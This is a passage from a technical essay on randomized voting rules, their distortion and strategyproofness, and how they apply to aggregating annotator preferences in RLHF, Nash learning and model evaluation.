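| Maximal lottery | 33% | 56% | 11% |
| Half veto, half maximal | 22% | 55% | 23% |

To see why the mixture works, consider any group of alternatives, such as those near the best one, and call every other alternative an outsider. For each member of the group, some share of voters rank at least one outsider above it. Let q be the smallest of these shares. If q is low, nearly all voters rank the same member of the group above every outsider. Let ℓ be the chance that the draw picks an outsider that a random voter ranks below every member of the group. If ℓ is at most λq for every group, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ.

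The veto lottery keeps ℓ below q². Outsiders start with at most a share q of the first places, and every voter who ranks the whole group above an outsider still in play vetoes some outsider. The more voters agree that the outsiders are bad, the faster the outsiders lose their scores. For maximal lotteries, ℓ is at most q and never more than 1/2. The limits on ℓ are therefore:

| q | Veto lottery | Maximal lottery | Half of each | Half of each, divided by q |
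|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These limits allow ℓ = q for each lottery alone, so they guarantee only a distortion of at most 3. For the mixture, ℓ is at most 3q/4, so the distortion is at most 1 + 2 · 3/4 = 5/2. Ye proves that changing the weights can't improve on this, even if the weights depend on the profile.

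This rule has a distortion of 5/2, but strategyproof schemes can't have a distortion below 3 − 2/n, so voters can sometimes gain by lying when there are five or more of them. For example, suppose two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. The mixture gives a, b and c probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%. If one of the voters who rank b, c, a reports c, b, a instead, the probabilities become 37%, 27% and 37%. If that voter values b at 1, c at 0.9 and a at 0, the lie raises their expected utility from about 0.49 to 0.60.

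Later rules modify the two-player game that defines maximal lotteries. One player draws k alternatives from a lottery, the other names a single challenger, and a random voter picks their favourite among all of these. The first player's best lottery is called a *stable k-lottery*, and the rule draws one winner from it. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) reaches the bound in its title by making k random.

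Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, then reached a distortion of 2.1248. If a voter prefers the challenger to a share r of the lottery, the voter prefers it to all k draws with probability rᵏ. Using k = 2 already gives a distortion of 7/3. Cai and colleagues replace rᵏ with another increasing function of r, chosen to minimize the distortion. The main ideas of their analysis came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol also suggested the 5/2 rule to Frank.

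These rules aren't strategyproof either. A distortion of 2.1248 is below 3 − 2/n for three or more voters, so some voters can gain by lying. When they do, the guarantee applies to the reported preferences instead of the true ones.

### The spread behind the average

Random dictatorship has the same distortion in two different situations. With 100 voters on the star, it always picks an alternative whose total distance from the voters is 2.98 times the minimum. If 99 voters are at o and the last is halfway between o and a private favourite, it picks o with probability 99% and the private favourite, whose total distance is 199 times that of o, with probability 1%. The expected ratio is again 2.98.

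*Squared distortion* averages the square of the ratio, which gives large losses more weight. It separates the two cases, at about 9 on the star and 397 in the second example. Anshelevich and colleagues describe a rule called Random Referee, whose squared distortion stays below a constant however many voters and alternatives there are. It draws three voters at random and lets the third, the referee, choose between the favourites of the first two. In the second example, the lone voter's favourite almost never wins, because the referee is almost always at o.

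Random Referee is unanimous but not a random dictatorship, so it isn't strategyproof. A voter who might be one of the first two drawn can gain by naming a popular compromise instead of a favourite that the referee would reject. Every strategyproof scheme with finite distortion has the larger spread, because some voter always has a weight of at least 1/n, and that voter could be the outlier.

Among the manipulable rules, maximal lotteries limit how bad the winner can be, but the veto lottery doesn't, so neither does the 5/2 rule. Jia and Peng (2026), in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*, fix this by excluding alternatives that run out of score early in the veto process. Excluding those eliminated in the first tenth of the process removes at most 1% of the veto lottery's probability. No remaining alternative has a social cost more than 21 times the optimum, and the distortion of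 the 5/2 rule as a whole rises only to 2.508.

### How little randomness is enough

A lottery over hundreds of alternatives is hard to explain and to audit. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* therefore studies rules that publish a short list, possibly with repeated entries, and draw one entry uniformly at random. It proves that a list of constant length is enough to achieve distortion below 3, whatever the number of voters and alternatives. Jia and Peng show that 164 entries suffice, and that longer lists bring the distortion bound as close to 5/2 as desired. With 10,000 entries, their bound is about 2.61.

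Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that every profile has a lottery over just two alternatives, with possibly unequal chances, whose distortion is below 3 by a fixed amount. But the amount they guarantee is so small that one would have to take the natural logarithm of its reciprocal more than 4,000 times to bring it down to 1. No rule that draws from two alternatives can guarantee a distortion below 7/3.

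The result is more useful when there is a popular favourite, b. If half the voters rank b first, electing b with probability 2/3 and a suitable second alternative with probability 1/3 achieves 7/3. If only a quarter rank b first, the same method gives 2.85. A veto process selects the second alternative. All voters cast vetoes, but the initial scores come only from voters who don't rank b first.

Strategyproof schemes can't use such short lists without losing most of their welfare guarantee. Suppose a random dictatorship never gives more than K alternatives a chance of winning, and there are more than K voters and more than K alternatives. Then at most K voters can have positive weight, because K + 1 such voters could all have different favourites. At least one voter therefore has a weight of at least 1/K, so the distortion is at least 1 + 2(n − 1)/K. With 10,000 voters and 164 possible winners,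 it is at least 122.

### Without a map

Distances measure how poorly each alternative suits each voter, using the same scale for all voters. Without distances, we have to choose a scale, and the distortion then grows with the number of alternatives, m. A common choice is to make each voter's utilities add up to one. The best deterministic rules then have distortion of order m², while randomized rules can achieve order √m.

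Random dictatorship does badly on welfare. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and every voter ranks z second. Each of the other 99 is the first choice of the same number of voters, and each voter values their top two at 1/2 each and the rest at zero. Then choosing z gives 99 times as much welfare as random dictatorship.

However, the *harmonic rule*, another strategyproof scheme, by Craig Boutilier and colleagues, comes close to the best possible order. Half the time, it chooses an alternative uniformly at random. Otherwise, it gives each alternative 1/k points for every voter who ranks it k-th and draws the winner with probability proportional to these points. It is therefore one of Barberà's point voting schemes, so voters have no reason to lie.

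To bound the rule's distortion, let x be the best alternative, W its total utility, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. A voter who ranks x in place k values k alternatives at least as much as x, so x is worth at most 1/k to them, and W is at most x's score. If the score is at least n√(H/m), x wins with probability at least 1/(2√(mH)), so the distortion is at most 2√(mH). If the score is lower, W is below n√(H/m), and the uniform draw alone contributes n/(2m) to expected total utility, which gives the same bound. With 100 alternatives, the bound is about 46.

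Since H grows logarithmically, this is of order √(m log m). *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) gives a rule with distortion of order √m, so requiring strategyproofness increases distortion by at most a factor of order √(log m) here.

Strategyproofness loses more welfare when each voter's utilities run from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the favourite. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, use this scale and measure the share of the maximum total welfare that a scheme guarantees, which is one divided by the distortion. Random dictatorship guarantees a share of order 1/m. Their scheme picks a random alternative with probability 3/4, and otherwise draws a voter and picks at random from that voter's top √m alternatives. It guarantees a share of 0.37 · m^(−3/4). They also prove that, with enough voters, no strategyproof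 scheme based on rankings can guarantee more than order m^(−2/3).

The harmonic rule almost reaches this limit. Let kᵢ be the place in which voter i ranks x, uᵢ their utility for x, and S the sum of all kᵢ · uᵢ. Voter i values kᵢ alternatives at uᵢ or more, so the uniform draw provides at least S/(2m), and also at least n/(2m) because everyone's favourite is worth 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of 1/kᵢ is at least W²/S, so the other half of the rule elects x with probability at least W²/(2nHS). Whatever the values of W and S, these bounds together guarantee a share of at least

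1/(2 · m^(2/3) · H^(1/3)).

Rules that aren't strategyproof can guarantee a share of order 1/√m on this scale. One such rule chooses with equal probability between a uniform draw and a draw from a stable k-lottery, with k close to √m. The chance that a random voter prefers x to all k draws from the lottery is at most 1/(k + 1). Otherwise, the voter values the k draws together at least as much as x. So if E is the expected total welfare of one draw from the lottery, W is at most n/(k + 1) + kE. The uniform draw has expected welfare of at least n/m, so with k = √m the mixture guarantees at least W/(2√m).

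On this scale, the welfare loss from requiring strategyproofness is therefore at least a factor of order m^(1/6). This factor grows slowly but without limit, whereas the factor in the metric model never exceeds 1.42. The loss thus depends heavily on how one compares different voters' gains and losses, which the rankings don't determine.

With only three alternatives and many voters, random dictatorship guarantees about 50% of the best total welfare on the 0-to-1 scale. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that the best guarantee for a strategyproof scheme based only on rankings is between 61.6% and 64.1%. A scheme that also uses the utilities can guarantee more than 66%. It draws one voter, and how strongly that voter likes their second choice affects that alternative's chance of winning. This scheme isn't unanimous, since an alternative that everyone ranks first can still lose, so Hylland's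 theorem doesn't exclude it.

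## Randomized aggregation in AI systems

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons, in which annotators choose which of two responses to a prompt they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each response a score that predicts these choices, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. When annotators disagree about what the language model should say, the scores determine whose view prevails, so the reward model acts as a voting rule, with the annotators as voters and the possible responses as alternatives.

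### Reward learning as a Borda count

The usual reward model assumes that annotators prefer response x to response y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

and r is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and a large gap gives one close to 0 or 1.

With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, this model ranks responses by their Borda scores, which here means the share of comparisons with randomly chosen rivals that each response wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data, because otherwise adjusting its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

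In the earlier three-voter profile, where everyone ranks d second, d wins 2/3 of its comparisons and the others win 4/9 each. The best-fitting score for d is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other three. Training then multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results, where β measures how hard the developer optimizes. If all four responses start out equally likely, their probabilities become:

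| β | a, b and c each | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

So heavy optimization makes the model choose the compromise almost every time, whereas random dictatorship never chooses it.

Real reward models use the same parameters to score all responses, so they can't adjust each score separately. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that such a model can score one response above another that every annotator likes better. This can happen even if the scores are polynomials of any fixed degree or come from a small neural network.

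### Why optimization rewards lying

Suppose three of five annotators rank a over b over c, and the other two rank b over c over a. Response b wins 70% of its comparisons, a wins 60% and c wins 20%. A heavily optimized model nearly always gives b, although a is the Condorcet winner. If one of the three annotators who favour a claims to prefer c to b, b's win rate falls to 60%, and the model gives a and b equally often. The annotator gains under every utility function that fits their true ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that reward learning creates incentives to misreport preferences.

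The same reward model creates no incentive to lie if the system instead draws two responses at random and chooses between them with the probabilities that the model predicts. Since the predicted and actual average win rates agree, each response's chance of being chosen is proportional to its Borda score. This is the randomized Borda rule, which is strategyproof.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
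| Random pair, honest | 6/15 | 7/15 | 2/15 |
| Random pair, after the lie | 6/15 | 6/15 | 3/15 |
| Heavy optimization, honest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Heavy optimization, after the lie | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With the random pair, the lie only moves probability from b to c, which the annotator likes less than b, but with heavy optimization it moves probability from b to a.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for models that choose between two responses. If the mix of questions is the same in training and use, a model that picks responses with the probabilities it learned gives each annotator the same average utility as a system that asks a random annotator every time.

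But this protects honesty only if annotators always choose the response they prefer. In the usual model, they sometimes choose the other one, especially when their preference is weaker. An annotator who honestly chooses x over y only 70% of the time can gain by choosing x every time.

### What one dishonest annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators who judge responses by measurable features, such as length or politeness. Each annotator gives each feature a weight and values a response by the weighted sum of its features. The developer estimates these weights from the annotators' comparisons and looks for responses with the highest total value.

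In one of their examples, response a scores 1/2 on each of two features, and response b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature, and annotator 2 only about the second. If both report honestly, a wins with a total value of 1 to b's 3/4, and each annotator gets 1/2. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as annotator 2 likes it, a's reported total falls to 1/2 and b wins, which gives annotator 1 a value of 3/4 and annotator 2 a value of 0.

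The damage can be much greater with more annotators. Suppose the developer allows weights of up to 1, and 100 annotators each give a weight of 0.01 to a feature that only a has. One more annotator prefers b, which is worth only 0.01 to them. The total value is about 1 for a and 0.01 for b. If b also has a feature that nobody cares about, the last annotator can make b win by claiming to give that feature a weight of 1, which reduces the true total by 99%. The example requires the other annotators' preferences to be so weak that one liar can outweigh them all.

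Preventing such lies completely also limits the total value a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method, even one that uses chance, can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total value. In their worst case, the annotators again have different favourites and a common second choice, which each annotator values almost as much as their favourite. If everything else is worth almost nothing to them, the second choice has almost k times the total value of any favourite.

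The proof treats every unilateral part of a strategyproof scheme as a dictatorship, although such a part could sometimes choose the second-ranked response. An example shows that the bound still holds. Each annotator has 1,000 private favourites, all worth almost 1 and all ranked above the compromise. Even after the responses' names are randomly shuffled, a strategyproof unilateral part can't choose the compromise more often than it chooses any one of these favourites, so it chooses the compromise with probability at most 1/1,001. If there are enough responses, majority votes between random pairs of them rarely include the compromise either.

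Uniform random dictatorship reaches the bound if no response has negative value to anyone, because it chooses each annotator's favourite at least 1/k of the time. With 100 annotators, that guarantees only 1% of the highest possible total value.

The bound requires many possible responses. With only ten, and each annotator's utilities running from 0 to 1, the harmonic rule guarantees about 7.5% however many annotators there are. But a language model can produce an enormous number of responses, so the bound is relevant to it.

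### A median instead of a lottery

To avoid this loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the system can adjust each feature independently, for example by making responses more polite without changing their length. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
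3. Choose the behaviour with the best worst-case value for any weights within the margins of error.

With exact estimates, the system provides as much of a feature as possible if the median weight is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature. An annotator who wants more of a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, because the vote depends only on the sign of each weight. The method therefore gets honest reports without a lottery.

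In practice, estimation errors leave some room for profitable lies. If the comparisons cover all the features well, the gain from lying is at most of order √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. The shortfall in average value is at most of order

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n).

Because of the second term, each annotator must make many more comparisons as more annotators are added. With 100 annotators and ten features, that term falls to 1 only when each annotator makes 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

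The first term relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of annotators grows, which need not happen. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 but the average is 0.34. The method then removes a feature that would raise total value, no matter how many annotators take part. The assumption that features are independent is also hard to satisfy. For example, more detailed responses are usually longer.

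### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy, without reducing comparisons to a single score. A policy here assigns a probability to each possible response. For one prompt with finitely many responses, and without a penalty for departing from the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery. In the five-annotator example, Nash learning therefore always chooses a, the Condorcet winner.

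Developers can't list every possible response, so they approximate the solution by training a model against versions of itself, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the welfare that these methods guarantee. In their model, annotators' utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an annotator chooses x over y with probability σ(η · [u(x) − u(y)]). The parameter η controls how strongly choices depend on the difference in utility. Every choice is nearly a coin toss when η is close to 0. When η is large, annotators nearly always choose the response they prefer, so their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

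If each annotator makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

η/2 · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

for every number of responses. This is about 1.08 for η = 1 and 5 for η = 10. Nash learning achieves it exactly. The distortion of reward learning with unlimited optimization is at least about η for large η, and at most about η²/4.

An example with η = 10 shows where the loss comes from. About 4.8% of annotators value a at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. When annotators compare a with any other response, the minority nearly always chooses a, while the majority chooses the other response only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so the votes split equally between every pair of responses. A method that uses only these results can't distinguish a from the others, although a's average utility is five times as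 high.

The proof for Nash learning compares the Nash policy with the policy that has the highest welfare. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons. Win rates rise most steeply when the utility difference is near zero, and less steeply on average over the range from 0 to 1. The formula above is the ratio of the steepest slope to the average slope, and the highest welfare is at most that many times the Nash policy's welfare.

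When the developer limits how far the model may move from the original, Nash learning keeps this guarantee relative to the best policy within that limit. The distortion of reward learning can then grow exponentially with η.

These results concern welfare and assume that annotators report their comparisons honestly. Maximal lotteries can be manipulated, so Nash learning does not guarantee that honest reporting is an annotator's best strategy.

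The bound also concerns the average over all users, so some groups may do much worse. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that achieves the same bound for every group in a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method gives users different lotteries based on what the system knows about them. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 under this method and 1.28 under Nash learning.

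### Lotteries over models

Developers also use comparisons to rank whole models. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) that a maximal lottery over models can hide large differences between groups of users. They propose *robust lotteries*, which maximize the worst expected margin across the groups.

In one of their examples, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80% to 20%, so their preferences form a cycle. If more than half the votes come from English speakers, model 1 wins the combined vote against both others, and the maximal lottery always chooses it. Yet among Spanish speakers, model 1 wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3. The robust lottery chooses model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability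 1/3, which raises the lowest win rate in either group to 40%.

Khalaf and colleagues found a similar effect in votes on LMArena, a public site for comparing models. Across four language groups, the maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models and had a higher win rate in the worst-off group. The robust lottery protects groups against a poor result, but it isn't designed to encourage honest voting.

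### Drawing one annotator per response

A developer could apply random dictatorship directly by picking an annotator at random for each response and having the model answer as that person would want. If 70 of 100 annotators want blunt feedback on essays and 30 want gentle feedback, the model would be blunt 70% of the time, whereas heavy optimization would make it blunt almost every time.

This requires predicting what each annotator would want for every new prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the developer does not need to keep a separate model for each person. If annotators judge responses by weighted features and each question offers two responses, a single model that randomizes its answers can give every annotator the same expected utility as the lottery, or come as close as desired. The match holds on average over all questions, so on a particular question the model's probabilities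 can differ from the shares of annotators who prefer each response.

In this setting, a majority vote on each question is also strategyproof and unanimous. The random dictatorship theorem doesn't apply because the assumptions rule out many of the preferences required for its proof. The main reason to pick an annotator at random is therefore to give each view a share of the answers.

A draw that chooses each option in proportion to its support can lose a lot of welfare if a minority has much more at stake. Suppose 90 people each prefer x by 0.1 and 10 people each prefer y by 1. Total welfare is higher by 1 under y, but the draw chooses x 90% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion has no bound when they measure welfare relative to a coin toss.

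They found only limited losses in four datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Random dictatorship still left some people worse off than a coin toss would, but so did RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare. When choices closely followed preferences, individual welfare varied least under random dictatorship.

### Many small decisions and one irreversible one

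Across 1,000 independent requests for essay feedback, between about 670 and 730 responses would be blunt in 95% of cases, so each view gets close to its share. If the group has to make a single irreversible decision, however, the minority view has a 30% chance of deciding it entirely, and no later draw can make up for that.

A system can make thousands of decisions, but a person may be affected by only one of them. If a system drew an annotator at random each time it allocated a kidney, every view would decide its share of cases over thousands of transplants. But a patient denied a kidney because of an unusual view couldn't benefit from later draws. If one annotator in 100 favours dangerous medical advice, drawing an annotator for each of a million medical questions would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers. In Amar's legislature, other members could outvote an eccentric, but a user whose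 question is assigned to an eccentric annotator gets only that annotator's answer.

The developer can exclude dangerous responses before annotators report. The rule stays strategyproof as long as the exclusions don't depend on the annotators' reports. But this gives the developer a power over the outcome that the lottery was meant to share among the annotators.

Drawing lots makes the system harder to audit, because someone who asks the same question twice may get different answers. An operator who can secretly repeat the draw can choose the result. For example, a response with a 10% chance of being drawn has a 41% chance of coming up at least once in five draws. To prevent this, the operator could commit to the random numbers before seeing the reports and publish them afterwards. A single model that imitates the lottery has no record of which annotator's view it followed.

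Strategyproofness also doesn't stop people from adding fake annotators. If ten of 100 annotators favour x, then 50 fake accounts raise x's chance of winning under uniform random dictatorship from 10% to 60/150, or 40%. Under majority rule, 81 fake accounts would make x win, but fewer would have no effect. The danger is greater if developers learn from unvetted users instead of hired annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from users, with a filter for the quality of their answers.

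Fixed weights for verified people or groups would limit the effect of fake accounts. But whoever sets the weights decides how much influence each view has. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that in ordinary RLHF, the choice of who labels the data already determines this influence implicitly.

### A parliament that only imagines a lottery

Philosophers have used a similar idea to decide what someone should do if they are unsure which moral theory is correct. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) describes a model he developed with Toby Ord, in which each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is. The delegates bargain and vote believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but the parliament always chooses the option with the most votes.

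The imagined lottery gives minorities something to bargain with, since even a few votes can change the probabilities. Choosing the option with the most votes then avoids the risk of drawing one that almost nobody supports. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives an example in which delegates choose a dinner. Forty care only about human welfare and favour pork pie. Thirty object to harming pigs but not clams, and favour linguine with clams. Ten object to both, and favour lentil curry. Twenty object only to pork. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, because nobody objects to it strongly.

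They distinguish this from random dictatorship because the delegates bargain before they vote. But the bargain has to be binding. In the three-voter profile, suppose each voter values their favourite at 1, d at 0.8 and everything else at 0. If all three vote for d, each gets 0.8. A voter who breaks the agreement and names their favourite gets 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 0.8, or about 0.87, on average. If all three break it, each averages only 1/3. The incentive to name one's favourite, which makes random dictatorship strategyproof, therefore also undermines voluntary compromises.

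Newberry and Ord can assume that their delegates never discover how the parliament really decides, because the delegates are imaginary. They suggest that similar assumptions could remove other incentives to misreport, but accept that real legislators would notice the deception over time. An AI system could use the method to weigh moral theories, but annotators would have the usual reasons to vote tactically if they learned that the option with the most votes always wins.

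### Do annotators lie?

There is little evidence so far that annotators lie strategically. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that annotators can benefit from lying, but they don't measure how often it happens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may be strategic, ideologically motivated, or simply inattentive. Hired annotators probably have less reason to lie than activists or companies with a stake in what a model says. To lie effectively, they would also need to know how the developer combines their answers with everyone else's.

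There is better evidence that many answers don't reflect settled preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined two datasets and found that inconsistent answers were biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The paper suggests that people often have no real opinion, form one on the spot or understand the same question differently.

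A strategyproof rule can't correct such answers, because the annotators aren't trying to gain anything. Payments might encourage more careful reports. The economics survey describes schemes that reward people based on how their answers relate to other people's, even if nobody can check the truth directly. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

Using one randomly drawn annotator's answer also makes errors more likely when a question has a correct answer. If each of 101 annotators independently has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, a randomly drawn one is right 60% of the time, while the majority is right about 98% of the time. Majority rule between two options is already strategyproof, so a lottery would reduce accuracy without giving annotators any more reason to answer honestly.
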